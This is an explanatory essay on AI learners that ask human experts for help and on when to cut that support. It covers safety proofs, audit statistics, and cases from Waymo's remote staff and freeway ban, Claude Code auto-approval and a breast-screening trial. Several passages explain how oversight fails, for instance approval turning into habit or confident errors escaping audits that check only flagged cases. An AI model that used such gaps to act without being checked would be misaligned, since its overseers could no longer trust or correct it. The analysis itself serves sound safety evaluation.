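Plaut and colleagues prove that to guarantee safety with less and less help, it is not enough to assume that an action the expert considers right in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Even under this assumption, for any learner whose query rate falls to zero, there are tasks in which the expert is perfectly safe and the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe once the number of time steps, T, is large enough.

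They prove it by constructing such a task. Each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and they divide this range into equal sections. In every section, one of two actions is always safe, and a coin toss decides which. The other action is slightly risky in the middle of the section and safe at its edges. Since both actions are safe at the edges, the right action can change from one section to the next without a jump in risk. Similar situations therefore have similar risks, but the machine can't use an answer from one section to work out the right action in the next.

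Suppose a learner makes 1,000,000 decisions across 10,000 sections, and L, the fastest rate at which risk can change with distance, is 1. The wrong action then has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing catastrophe in the middle of a section and a 1 in 40,000 chance on average. A learner that guesses is wrong half the time, so its average risk is 1 in 80,000 per decision. Over a million decisions these risks add up to 12.5, so the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−12.5), or 1 in 270,000. If it asks 1,000 questions, each in a different section, it still has to guess in the other 9,000, and its chance improves only to about 1 in 77,000.

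This learner could survive by asking one question in each section, which would mean asking about only 1% of its decisions. The theorem holds because a harder task can have more sections. But adding sections also makes each mistake less dangerous, so a learner that guesses would survive 29% of the time with 100,000 sections and 88% with a million. The number of sections must therefore be much larger than the number of questions but much smaller than the number of decisions. If the query rate keeps falling as T grows, such a number always exists, and the learner's chance of survival falls towards zero even if it knows L and every situation in advance.

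### What makes it possible

The expert in this construction can follow any of 2^10,000 rules, one for each combination of coin tosses. The positive result requires a simpler set of rules. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which every combination of answers is given by some rule in the set. If a doctor refers every patient whose temperature is above a cutoff, the set of cutoffs has a VC dimension of 1, because either answer is possible for a single patient, but no cutoff refers the cooler of two patients and not the hotter one. The set of rules in the construction with 10,000 sections has a VC dimension of 10,000.

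Plaut and colleagues assume that the learner knows a set of rules that includes the expert's, and that its VC dimension stays fixed as T grows. They also assume that situations don't cluster too heavily in a small region. A stricter measure of simplicity, the Littlestone dimension, lets them drop the assumption about clustering. They keep the assumption about similar situations, which they call local generalization:

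added risk of borrowing an answer ≤ L × distance between the two situations

If L is 1 and two patients are 0.01 apart on the chosen scale, using the doctor's decision about one for the other adds at most one percentage point of risk. This assumption is necessary too. Without it, any departure from the expert could be instantly fatal, so the learner would have to make no mistakes. The researchers prove that no learner can guarantee this while its query rate falls to zero, even with a simple set of rules.

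The algorithm starts with a finite list of policies that closely approximates the full set, and gives each policy equal weight. For each decision it then does the following:

1. With a small fixed probability, it asks the expert as a random check. Policies that would have chosen differently lose weight.
2. If there is no random check, it picks a policy by lottery, in which policies with more weight have a better chance, and sees which action that policy proposes.
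3. It searches its memory for the most similar situation in which the expert took that same action. If even that one is too far away, it asks the expert and stores the answer.
4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

In step 3, the learner ignores nearby situations in which the expert did something else. If a triage aid is about to send a patient home, it needs a record of a similar patient whom the doctor sent home.

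The random checks limit how many mistakes the learner makes, and the distance rule limits how much risk each one adds. With one input dimension and a million decisions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner makes at most about 100 mistakes. It never acts on an answer given for an input more than 0.0001 away from the current one, so if L is 1, each mistake adds at most 0.01 percentage points of risk. The total added risk is therefore at most about 1%. In longer runs the number of mistakes grows, but the risk each one adds falls faster, so the total approaches zero.

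The learner gets no feedback on how risky its actions were. The guarantee still holds for every pattern of risk that satisfies local generalization, so designers don't have to list the dangerous actions in advance.

The hospital triage aid's query rate doesn't fall quite as its managers would expect, because the learner makes random checks on 10% of its decisions throughout the run. Only the questions prompted by unfamiliar situations become rarer as its memory fills up, and it asks those on about 1% of decisions over the whole run. The proof mainly shows that a learner designed for a longer run can ask at a lower rate from the start.

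### How slow the guarantee is

With n input dimensions, the limit on the query rate falls as T^(−1/(4n + 2)) and the limit on the added chance of catastrophe as T^(−1/(2n + 1)). The table shows both limits for a million decisions, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Input dimensions | Query rate | Added chance of catastrophe | Decisions needed for a 10% query rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 10⁶ |
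| 2 | 25% | 6% | 10¹⁰ |
| 5 | 53% | 28% | 10²² |
| 10 | 72% | 52% | 10⁴² |

A patient's age, temperature, heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen level already make five dimensions. With ten dimensions, a machine making a billion decisions every second would need about 3 × 10²⁵ years to reach a guaranteed query rate of 10%.

The guaranteed rate is so slow because the learner has to collect answers from all over the space of possible situations. Ten questions spaced 0.1 apart cover a line of length 1, but covering a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 at the same spacing takes 10 billion questions.

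These figures are upper limits, so a real learner may need far less help. Patients' measurements, for instance, tend to rise and fall together, so patients occupy only part of a ten-dimensional space. But the table also makes the guarantee look stronger than it is, because its figures leave out a logarithm in the limit on added risk. Including it raises the figure for one dimension from 1% to about 14%.

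### Rewards and irreversible environments

Avoiding catastrophe is rarely the only goal. A delivery robot that never leaves its depot is safe, but it delivers nothing. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues extend the result to tasks in which the learner earns rewards and its actions determine which situations it faces next. They compare the learner with an expert who starts from the same place but chooses their own actions. If the expert reaches Heaven and the learner reaches Hell, the learner's regret is nearly the maximum.

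The learner still combines random checks with a distance rule. The proof treats each departure from the expert's path as a catastrophe that can lose, at most, all the reward the learner could still have earned. Over T decisions that each earn at most 1, this is no more than T. The lost reward is therefore at most about T times the total chance of a departure. Since that chance approaches zero, the lost reward per decision does too.

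The 2025 algorithm also has a lower limit on the query rate, which falls as T^(−1/(2n + 2)). After a million decisions, the limit is about 3% for one dimension and 53% for ten. Reaching 10% with ten dimensions takes 10²² decisions instead of 10⁴², but even 10²² is far out of reach. In return, the limit on added catastrophe is slightly weaker, rising from 1% to about 3% for one dimension. The loss of reward per decision has the same 3% limit.

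Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. Approximating the full set of policies takes a lot of computation, and the learner must measure the distance between situations perfectly, which no current method can do. The learner also begins with no knowledge. They suggest a set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions, which seems likely, since most of the learners in robotics experiments start from demonstrations.

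They also note that a standard technique removes the need to know T in advance. The learner can plan for 1,000 decisions, then start again with a plan for 2,000, then 4,000, and so on. Its random checks become rarer with each new plan, so the query rate falls over time, but the schedule doesn't depend on how well the learner is doing.

### Bayesian learners

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of ways the world might work, gives each a probability, and revises the probabilities as it gathers evidence. It can use its remaining uncertainty to decide when to ask for help, so it doesn't need to measure the distance between situations.

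Kosoy's learner has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the expert. From time to time it picks a hypothesis at random, favoring likelier ones, and follows the best plan for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the expert might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. If not, it lets the expert decide. It drops hypotheses that become too unlikely, so it asks less often as the list shrinks.

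The method relies on an expert who never enters a trap, so any action the expert might take is safe. The expert doesn't otherwise have to be very good. If they choose the best action only one time in 100 and a harmless but inferior one the rest of the time, the learner can still approach the best possible performance. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm is guaranteed only to come close to the expert's performance.

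For a learner that plans about a million decisions ahead, Kosoy's formulas give limits of about 32 questions and a loss of about 3% of the possible reward, if only the length of the plan counts. But both limits are also multiplied by the number of hypotheses raised to the power of 1.5. With 100 hypotheses, they become 1,000 times larger, and the limit on lost reward guarantees nothing because it is far above 100%.

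Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow an infinite list of possible worlds, which can include every world a computer program could simulate. Their learner considers only the most likely worlds, taking enough of them to cover, say, 95% of its belief. It then chooses the plan whose worst result across those worlds is best. It tends to ask the expert when the expert's way of acting seems likely to do much better than this cautious plan. Cohen and Hutter prove that the chance of asking approaches zero and that the learner eventually does at least as well as the expert.

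They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before. Suppose nobody in a laboratory has mixed two chemicals. One of the worlds the learner considers possible matches everything it has seen so far, but in that world mixing these chemicals would end all reward forever. No past observation can count against that world, so a sufficiently pessimistic learner continues to consider it and won't mix the chemicals unless the expert does so first. This works even if no designer thought of the danger.

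The learner may have to be extremely pessimistic. Suppose it initially gives the true world a 1% probability and the world with the deadly mixture a probability 1,000 times lower. To keep the chance of causing the event below 1%, the proof requires the learner to consider worlds that cover 99.99999% of its belief. It would then also avoid mixtures that might be useful. The guarantees about performance and asking for help apply only in the limit, with no indication of how long that takes. In general, nobody can do the necessary calculations in a reasonable time.

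*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) drops rewards, and its learner only tries to copy the expert. The learner keeps several models of what the expert might do, and gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. If one model predicts left 70% of the time and right 30%, while another predicts left 40% and right 60%, the learner goes left with 40% probability, goes right with 30%, and asks the expert with the remaining 30%.

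One test of this simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three demanding clients. The learner chose among about half a million models of the agent. Over 20 runs, it asked an average of 487 questions in 32,768 steps, and no client ever left because of bad recommendations. It asked in 1.5% of all steps, or about 4% of the steps in which a client needed a recommendation, since that happened in only three steps out of eight.

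The simulation also shows that a learner can need far less help than the proven limit allows. If the learner began by treating all the models as equally likely, the general theorem would have allowed it to ask for help at every step for more than 10⁵⁰ steps. However, the true expert was one of the learner's models, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is often unrealistic outside a simulation.

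Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, return to reward-seeking learners and give the rates that were missing in 2020. Real rewards in their model lie between 0 and 1, but the learner believes that a large negative reward is possible. Once it is used to high rewards, it has little to gain from an untried scheme and a lot to lose. It hands control to an expert when its expected future reward falls below a set level. It also does so at random, to discover good strategies that only its experts know. They prove that the learner matches or beats the best of several experts on all but roughly T^(2/3) of its T decisions, which is about 10,000 when T is a million.

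The chance of a random handover falls with each step, to 1% by the millionth, but each handover lasts longer than the one before. For a learner that looks about 100 steps ahead, a handover around the millionth step lasts about 230 steps, and the gap between handovers averages about 100 steps, so the expert would still be in control about 70% of the time. That share would fall to about 4% only around the trillionth step. The method is also an idealization, since no computer can carry out its calculations exactly.

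### The expert in the proofs

Plaut and colleagues assume that the expert always gives the same answer in the same situation. Suppose a hospital changes its rule for patients with chest pain halfway through a million decisions. The learner remembers many similar patients treated under the old rule, so new patients look familiar and it doesn't ask for help. Random checks would reveal the change, but before the learner favoured the new rule, it might need about as many checks on chest pain patients as had supported the old one. The proofs also don't cover experts whose skill declines because they get less practice.

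Some other methods are more flexible about how the expert behaves. Cohen and colleagues let the expert act partly at random and change over time, as long as one of the learner's models describes how. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) treats expert answers as something the learner may need to correct. If a doctor consistently overestimates a certain risk, the learner can learn to correct for this, and the paper's guarantee includes the errors the learner makes in the meantime. But the best correction for each expert has to follow a fixed formula, so the doctor still can't change in arbitrary ways.

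The proofs also require an expert who is always available and answers before the learner has to act, but a surgeon may be busy with another patient. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* allows the set of available experts to change over time. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) removes the expert altogether. Its learner has an existing policy that works well in familiar situations, and at each step it either follows that policy or does nothing. Doing nothing always earns 0, while following the policy can earn up to 1 or cause unlimited harm.

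A cautious learner can provably do well if its situations keep coming from the same source. It experiments only where a mistake would be tolerable, and stops where the evidence already shows that the policy does harm. There is also a proof that caution is sometimes not enough. If every situation is very unfamiliar, the policy might earn 1 unit of reward each time or cause a disaster, and the learner can't find out which without taking the risk. Its best choice is to do nothing, even if it gives up a million units of reward over a million decisions. Doing nothing must also be safe, as it is when a triage aid leaves a patient in the normal queue for a nurse, but not when a car is travelling at 110 kilometres an hour.

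Finally, the expert has to be extremely safe, because the learner's regret only measures how much worse it does than the expert. Suppose the expert causes a catastrophe once in every 100,000 decisions. The expert's chance of getting through a million decisions safely is then about 0.005%, so a learner certain to cause a catastrophe would have a regret of only about 0.005%. To have a 99% chance of getting through a million decisions safely, the expert could cause a catastrophe only about once in 100 million decisions.

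The expert's own choices must be this safe, but the expert doesn't have to recognize every dangerous plan a machine might propose. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person may never cause a certain disaster because the steps leading to it are too complicated to occur to them. The same person might watch a machine take those steps and not realize that they should intervene. So it is easier to find an expert who can show a safe action than one who can catch every unsafe one. Plaut and colleagues still require an expert who is almost always safe, and suggest that where no such person exists, it may be better not to use a learning machine.

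## Deciding when to reduce support, and what deployed systems show

In the proofs, designers choose in advance how often the learner asks for help. A hospital or taxi company has to decide as it goes along how much help to withdraw, usually without knowing exactly how good the machine has become. It can base that decision on a date, a budget, the machine's confidence, or a test.

### Four rules for cutting support

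A fixed schedule reduces help over time regardless of what the machine has learned, as in EAPO and Easy-IIL. A budget, like the one in ThriftyDAgger, limits how many questions the machine may ask per month or in total. With a confidence threshold, the machine asks whenever its confidence is too low, as Chernova and Veloso's simulated car did. With a promotion rule, the machine works more independently once it has passed a test, which is one of the options in the Cycle-of-Learning.

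| Rule | If the machine stops improving | If its performance drops |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | Help keeps falling | Help keeps falling until someone changes the schedule |
| Budget | Help stays at the limit, or ends when the total runs out | The machine can't ask more than the limit allows |
| Confidence threshold | Requests level off, if confidence is accurate | Requests rise, if confidence drops too |
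| Promotion after a test | Help stays where it is, unless the machine passes by luck | Nothing changes until someone tests the machine again |

Suppose the hospital's triage aid stops improving in its sixth month. It sees 1,000 patients a month, refers 350 of them and misjudges 26 (4%) of the other 650. If a schedule still cuts referrals to 100, the aid has to sort another 250 patients, all of whom it would have referred as difficult. If it misjudges 20% of them, it makes 50 more mistakes, so the total nearly triples to 76 even though the aid is no worse than before. A schedule is safer during training, when developers can test the finished policy before anyone relies on it.

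A budget of 100 referrals a month would lead to the same 76 mistakes. It protects the doctors' time, but it fails when the aid needs help most. If winter infections raise the number of difficult patients from 350 to 500, the aid still refers only 100. With a total budget, such as 5,000 questions, systems that learn slowly run out of questions before they become competent.

The confidence threshold is the only one of these rules that can restore support without anyone stepping in. When unfamiliar patients arrive and the aid's confidence falls, referrals rise the same day. But this works only for problems that lower its confidence. If the hospital buys blood pressure monitors that read slightly low, the aid may sort patients wrongly while its confidence stays high. Retraining can also raise the aid's confidence without improving its skill, and referrals then fall anyway.

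A promotion rule keeps support in place until there is evidence for cutting it, but repeated testing weakens that evidence. Suppose the hospital lets the aid work alone once it makes no more than two mistakes on 100 new cases. An aid that is wrong 5% of the time has a 12% chance of passing. If the hospital repeats the test every month with fresh cases, the same aid has a 78% chance of passing at least once in a year. The hospital can avoid this by combining the results of all the tests. Over the year's 1,200 cases, the aid would make about 60 mistakes, and the 2% pass mark allows only 24.

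The hospital also needs a rule for demoting the aid, and it should require less evidence to demote it than to promote it, because restoring support unnecessarily takes some of the doctors' time, whereas leaving it off too long harms patients. The hospital can limit the restored support to cases where performance has dropped, for instance by sending every chest pain patient to a doctor while the aid goes on sorting sprains. Restoring support is possible only if the hospital still employs enough doctors and they have not lost their skill through lack of practice.

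### How much evidence a cut needs

Before it cuts support, the hospital needs an upper limit on how often the aid is wrong when it works alone. Suppose doctors check n of these decisions and find no mistakes. If the true error rate is p and mistakes are independent of each other, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3. If the error rate were above 3/n, the doctors would have had at least a 95% chance of finding a mistake. So after a clean record,

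95% upper bound on the error rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 3,000 checks without a mistake, the hospital can be reasonably confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. One mistake would raise this upper bound to about 4.7 divided by the number of checks, so the doctors would need about 4,700 checks to support the same claim.

How low the error rate must be before the aid can work alone depends on how much worse a mistake is than a question. If a mistake is 100 times as bad, the rate must be below 1%, which takes 300 checks without an error to establish. If a mistake is 1,000 times as bad, the rate must be below 0.1%, which takes 3,000. Plaut and colleagues' proofs may require an expert who causes a catastrophe less than once in 100 million decisions. Establishing that by counting would take 300 million decisions without one.

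Checks are expensive, so a hospital would probably examine only a sample. If doctors audit 5% of the decisions that the aid makes alone, it must make 60,000 decisions to provide 3,000 checks. An aid that sorts 900 patients a month without help would take more than five and a half years to make that many. The 300 checks needed for a 1% limit would take less than seven months.

The formula applies only if the machine stays the same, but the hospital retrains its aid every week. Each version sorts about 225 patients alone, and the doctors audit about 11 of them. If they find no errors in those 11, they can rule out only error rates above about 24%. The developers could also run each new version on all the patients the doctors have already checked, which would catch many errors introduced by retraining. But this wouldn't test the new version on conditions that none of those patients had, and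 it would stop being a fair test once developers started adjusting the aid to do well on those patients.

The doctors may also overlook mistakes. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. They should judge each patient before they see the aid's decision, because someone who has just read a plausible answer may accept it too easily.

### Why audits must be random

Doctors who see only the patients that the aid refers learn nothing about the patients it sorts with confidence. Of the two aids compared earlier, the competent one made 18 mistakes and the overconfident one made 135, but both referred the same number of patients. The doctors could therefore discuss every referral in detail without noticing the difference.

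A random audit of 5% of the 900 patients that each aid sorted alone would cover 45 patients per aid. The doctors would expect to find about one mistake by the competent aid and about seven by the overconfident one, so a single month would usually be enough to tell them apart, although proving that an aid is very good takes years.

Other ways of choosing cases bias the audit. Patients who complain or come back to the hospital reveal some mistakes, but a patient whose mild heart attack went unnoticed may do neither. Checking the lowest-confidence decisions finds more mistakes per hour of the doctors' time, but misses the high-confidence errors that the audit is meant to find. The hospital can still check doubtful cases more often if every decision has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. It might check 20% of the lower-confidence decisions and 2% of the rest, then count each mistake in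 the first group as five and each in the second as 50.

The share of decisions audited also determines how quickly the hospital would notice a drop in performance. When doctors check 5% of decisions, they find one mistake in 20 on average, whatever the error rate. If the rate jumps from 0.1% to 2%, the aid makes about 1,000 decisions, including 20 mistakes, before the doctors find one of them, so the hospital has to audit more to react sooner. Restoring support after a single discovered mistake would rarely be a false alarm, since doctors would find a mistake only about every 20,000 decisions if the rate were still 0.1%.

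Random audits therefore keep the human workload from falling to zero. Even if the aid stops asking questions altogether, doctors still have to check some of its decisions for as long as the hospital wants to know whether it is safe. For the same reason, Plaut and colleagues' learner makes random checks even in familiar situations.

### Waymo's remote staff

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. When a car's software is uncertain what to do, it can send a question to a remote worker. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that these workers answer specific requests but do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. The car can accept or reject their advice. As of February 17, 2026, about 70 workers were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

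Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo's cars were giving more than 400,000 rides a week, so each ride used less than 1.8 minutes of staff time on average. That includes time spent waiting for requests and the work of a special team that deals with collisions and emergency services, but not the work of people who clean, repair and retrieve the cars. By this measure, Waymo has removed most of the work of a taxi driver, who is busy for the whole ride.

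But staff time doesn't measure how often the cars ask for help, and Waymo has not published that rate. When Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how often remote staff help their vehicles, all seven declined to answer, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Without that number, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether its cars ask for help less often per mile than they did a year ago or whether its staff answer faster.

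Remote workers also make mistakes. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. Waymo's cars can reject bad advice, but this one did not. Asking for help made the outcome worse, and a rule based only on the car's uncertainty does not account for that risk.

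### The San Francisco power cut

During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, many Waymo cars needed help from the same few remote workers at once. A substation fire had left nearly a third of the city without power, and many traffic lights were dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed.

In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above their usual level and answers took longer. Some cars waited at junctions for answers, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

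Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Some stops were unrelated to dark signals, and ordinary traffic may have caused others. Waymo also points out that a long stop doesn't prove the car needed help, which only an expert review of each case could establish. Likewise, a count of requests doesn't show how often help was needed.

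According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, people had to retrieve at least 63 Waymo cars, and Waymo cars delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes. The head of the city's emergency department told a hearing in March 2026 that problems with the cars had begun almost immediately. The Voice of San Francisco reported that the department called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and that one employee spent 53 minutes on hold.

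Such a system can jam quickly. Suppose 70 remote workers look after 800 cars and spend one minute on each request. If each car asks once an hour, about 13 requests arrive every minute and hardly any car waits. Now suppose that dark traffic signals make each car ask after every six minutes of driving. The staff can answer 70 requests a minute, which is as many as 420 moving cars produce. The other 380 cars stand still, either waiting for an answer or getting one. The real numbers were surely different, but an average query rate is a poor guide to how many staff a company needs, because a single cause can make many cars ask for help at once.

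Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts, so they can cross dark junctions with fewer requests, and by setting up an alert for sudden surges. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it introduced the confirmations as a precaution during its early deployment and is now adapting them to the size of its fleet. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut, which suggests many of the requests were unnecessary.

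Still, requests don't become safe to drop just because a larger fleet is a reason to want fewer of them. The best evidence of safety would be how often remote workers told a car to wait when it had proposed to go. If they had correctly approved 3,000 such proposals in a row, the rate of unsafe proposals would probably be below 0.1%. Waymo's accounts of the power cut don't include how often workers overruled the cars. The query rate at dark signals will now fall because engineers have changed the cars' information about the power supply and the rules for when they ask, not because the cars learned from the answers they received that evening. The change may well be an improvement.

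### Freeways and the crash record

Waymo has twice had to restore human support on freeways after withdrawing it. It began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. In May 2026, several of its cars drove into sections closed for construction, and it stopped freeway rides. Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that the service was returning by late July.

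The corrections did not solve the problem. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every city that had them. According to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), the company is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, and the ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work.

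This demotion covers only one part of the task. On city streets the cars still drive with no one inside to take over, and they give more than half a million rides a week. Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in the construction zones, so the regulator acted before anyone was hurt. That was sensible, because serious crashes are too rare to serve as an early warning, and driving into a closed lane full of workers is a serious error even if the car hits nobody.

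The ban came when Waymo's crash record looked very good. On its safety page, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. That is 82% fewer than its estimate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. An independent study by a safety institute, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), the advantage ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, while in Austin Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, based on a small sample.

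The crash record is compatible with the ban. Waymo's estimate for human drivers excludes freeways, so the 82% figure compares its cars with human driving on city streets. Even on roads that the figures cover, construction closures would make up so little of the mileage that a car could handle them badly and still have an excellent average. The crash rates also come from cars that could ask remote staff for help, so they can't show how well the cars would drive without it.

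In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), MIT researcher Bryan Reimer points out that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the recorded miles may come from a different system than the one on the road today. The triage aid has the same problem after each weekly retraining, although Waymo collects evidence much faster.

Waymo reports no crashes that caused serious injury or death in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, and lists all three cities as a 100% reduction. However, the 3/n rule, with n counting miles instead of decisions, gives very different upper bounds on the rate of these crashes in each city.

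| City | Miles without a driver | Human rate per million miles | Upper bound for Waymo per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.22 | 0.35 |

The evidence is strong in Los Angeles, where even the upper bound is less than a third of the human rate. The upper bound is only slightly below the human rate in Austin, and above it in Atlanta. Over the distance Waymo's cars drove in Atlanta, human drivers would have had about two such crashes, with about a 15% chance of having none by luck. Waymo's cars may be just as safe in Atlanta as in Los Angeles, but the Atlanta record alone can't establish that.

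### Programming agents and their users

Waymo and its regulators decide how much support its cars get, whereas with Claude Code each user decides. Anthropic's 2026 study of autonomy, based on millions of interactions with its agents, found that experienced users skip manual approval about twice as often as new users but also interrupt the agent more often.

This pattern could have arisen even if the agent had not improved. Users may have learned when the agent is reliable. People who trusted it from the start may also have been more likely to become experienced users, while the sceptics stopped using it. Anthropic also suggests that part of the change may come from users adjusting the settings to suit themselves, since the program asked for approval of every action by default.

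A comparison over time among Anthropic's own staff comes closer to measuring change in the machine itself. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell 39%, from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026). Fewer interventions could by themselves mean that people had become careless, but the rise in success makes that less likely. Anthropic also released stronger models during those months. But the staff had four more months of practice and may have learned to give the agent clearer instructions, and the figures can't separate these causes.

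The agent also stops on its own to ask for clarification, and at least on the most complex tasks, it does so about twice as often as people interrupt it. AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode* singles out this result as the study's main surprise. A large part of the supervision therefore depends on the agent noticing that it needs help. The ratio doesn't show whether the agent asks at the right moments, because it would also be high if the agent asked many trivial questions or if users had stopped paying attention and rarely interrupted. Tests such as HiL-Bench, in which the researchers know what is missing, are better evidence on that point.

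Anthropic concludes that people give its models less freedom than the models could handle. This may be true, but the study's figures are weak support for it. They measure how much freedom people gave the agent, and tests of ability measure what it can do at its best. The decision to stop approving its actions depends on how often it does something harmful when nobody checks, and measuring that would require a random audit of unsupervised sessions.

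Anthropic has since made the decision for many of its users, announcing in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that automatic approval would be the standard setting on several plans. The company argued that manual review can become a habit, because users approve 97% of the requests they see, and that automatic approval did as well as manual review or better on every measure it tested. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it benefits when its agents work longer without stopping. The 97% approval rate also doesn't show how well users review requests. They may be reviewing perfectly if 97% of the requests are harmless, but if 10% are harmful, they are approving most of the harmful ones. One way to find out would be to include requests that users should refuse and count how many they approve.

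The new default also changes how to interpret future rates of automatic approval. An increase used to reflect, at least in part, users' choices. On these plans, automatic approval now happens unless the user objects, so the rate could double without any change in the agent's skill or users' trust.

### A trial of AI in breast screening

Several things change at once in the Waymo and Claude Code figures. A randomized trial can isolate the effect of cutting support, and Swedish researchers ran one, called MASAI, in breast cancer screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. In the trial, an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the AI's score and, on higher-risk images, its marks on suspicious areas.

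In a trial reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025, Hernström and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI or to the usual two readings.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |

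The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, from about 2.1 readings per woman to 1.2, and they found 29% more cancers with almost no increase in false alarms. The women were randomly assigned to groups, so differences between the women are unlikely to explain these results.

To check whether the AI had led radiologists to miss dangerous cancers even as they detected more overall, the researchers followed the women in both groups and counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. These include cancers that were visible on the mammogram but that nobody noticed. The results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, showed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was large enough to make an increase of more than about 18% with AI unlikely.

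Like a random audit, this follow-up could reveal confident mistakes, because it covered women whom the AI had scored as low risk and women whom the radiologists had sent home. It is slower than an audit because a missed cancer may take a year or two to cause symptoms.

The number of readings fell because the researchers used a finished AI system to decide when a second opinion was worthwhile. The AI did not learn from the radiologists during the trial, so the drop is not an example of a machine needing less help as it learned. The results are for radiologists and AI working together, and a different AI system or less experienced radiologists might do worse.

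A radiologist still read every mammogram. The trial supports replacing two readers with one for most women, but it provides no direct evidence about removing the remaining reader. Testing that would require a separate study of women whose images only the AI had read. To show that the AI missed fewer than one cancer per 10,000 women, researchers would have to follow 30,000 women and find no missed cancers.

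## Situations never seen in training

Trials and random audits measure how well a machine handles the cases that arrive while people are checking. A triage aid can pass years of audits and still misjudge the first patient with a new disease, because no audited case involved that disease. That patient then reaches a doctor only if the aid detects that the case differs from earlier ones.

### What can change

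Some changes show up in the information a machine receives, and others don't. The table gives five examples for the triage aid.

| What changes | Example | Could the aid notice from its inputs alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Nurses start dictating their notes, so the same symptoms appear in different words | Usually, because the text itself differs |
| Frequencies | Flu patients rise from 5% of arrivals to 30% | Not from one patient, but from a few days of patients |
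| Rules | The heart unit closes, so patients with the same notes now need a different decision | No |
| A new kind of object or agent | The first patients with a new disease arrive | Only if their notes differ from those of patients with known diseases |
| The link between a goal and its usual signs | The aid has learned to treat arrival by ambulance as urgent, and a strike brings heart attack patients in by taxi | It could notice fewer ambulances, but not that it had relied on the wrong sign |

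The flu wave is a distribution shift, not a new situation, because the aid has seen flu before and only its frequency has changed. If flu normally accounts for 5 of every 100 patients, a day with 15 or more flu cases among 100 patients would occur by chance less than once in a thousand days.

The closed heart unit is harder to notice. The aid's situation consists of the inputs it receives and the right answer to each:

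P(input and right answer) = P(input) × P(right answer given the input)

Suppose 10% of patients report chest pain both before and after the closure, but the share of those patients who should go to another hospital rises from 5% to 60%. Only the last factor in the formula has changed. The inputs look the same as before, so a detector that checks only inputs cannot reveal the change. The aid can learn of it only from results, from a doctor's answer or from being told.

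Many researchers define novelty relative to an agent's own experience. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck, 2023) instead defines it as a difference between two versions of the environment, so that evaluators can give different agents the same test. A change from dry roads to icy ones is then the same novelty for every car, even one that has trained on ice. This definition makes comparisons fair, but it doesn't show how well prepared a particular machine is.

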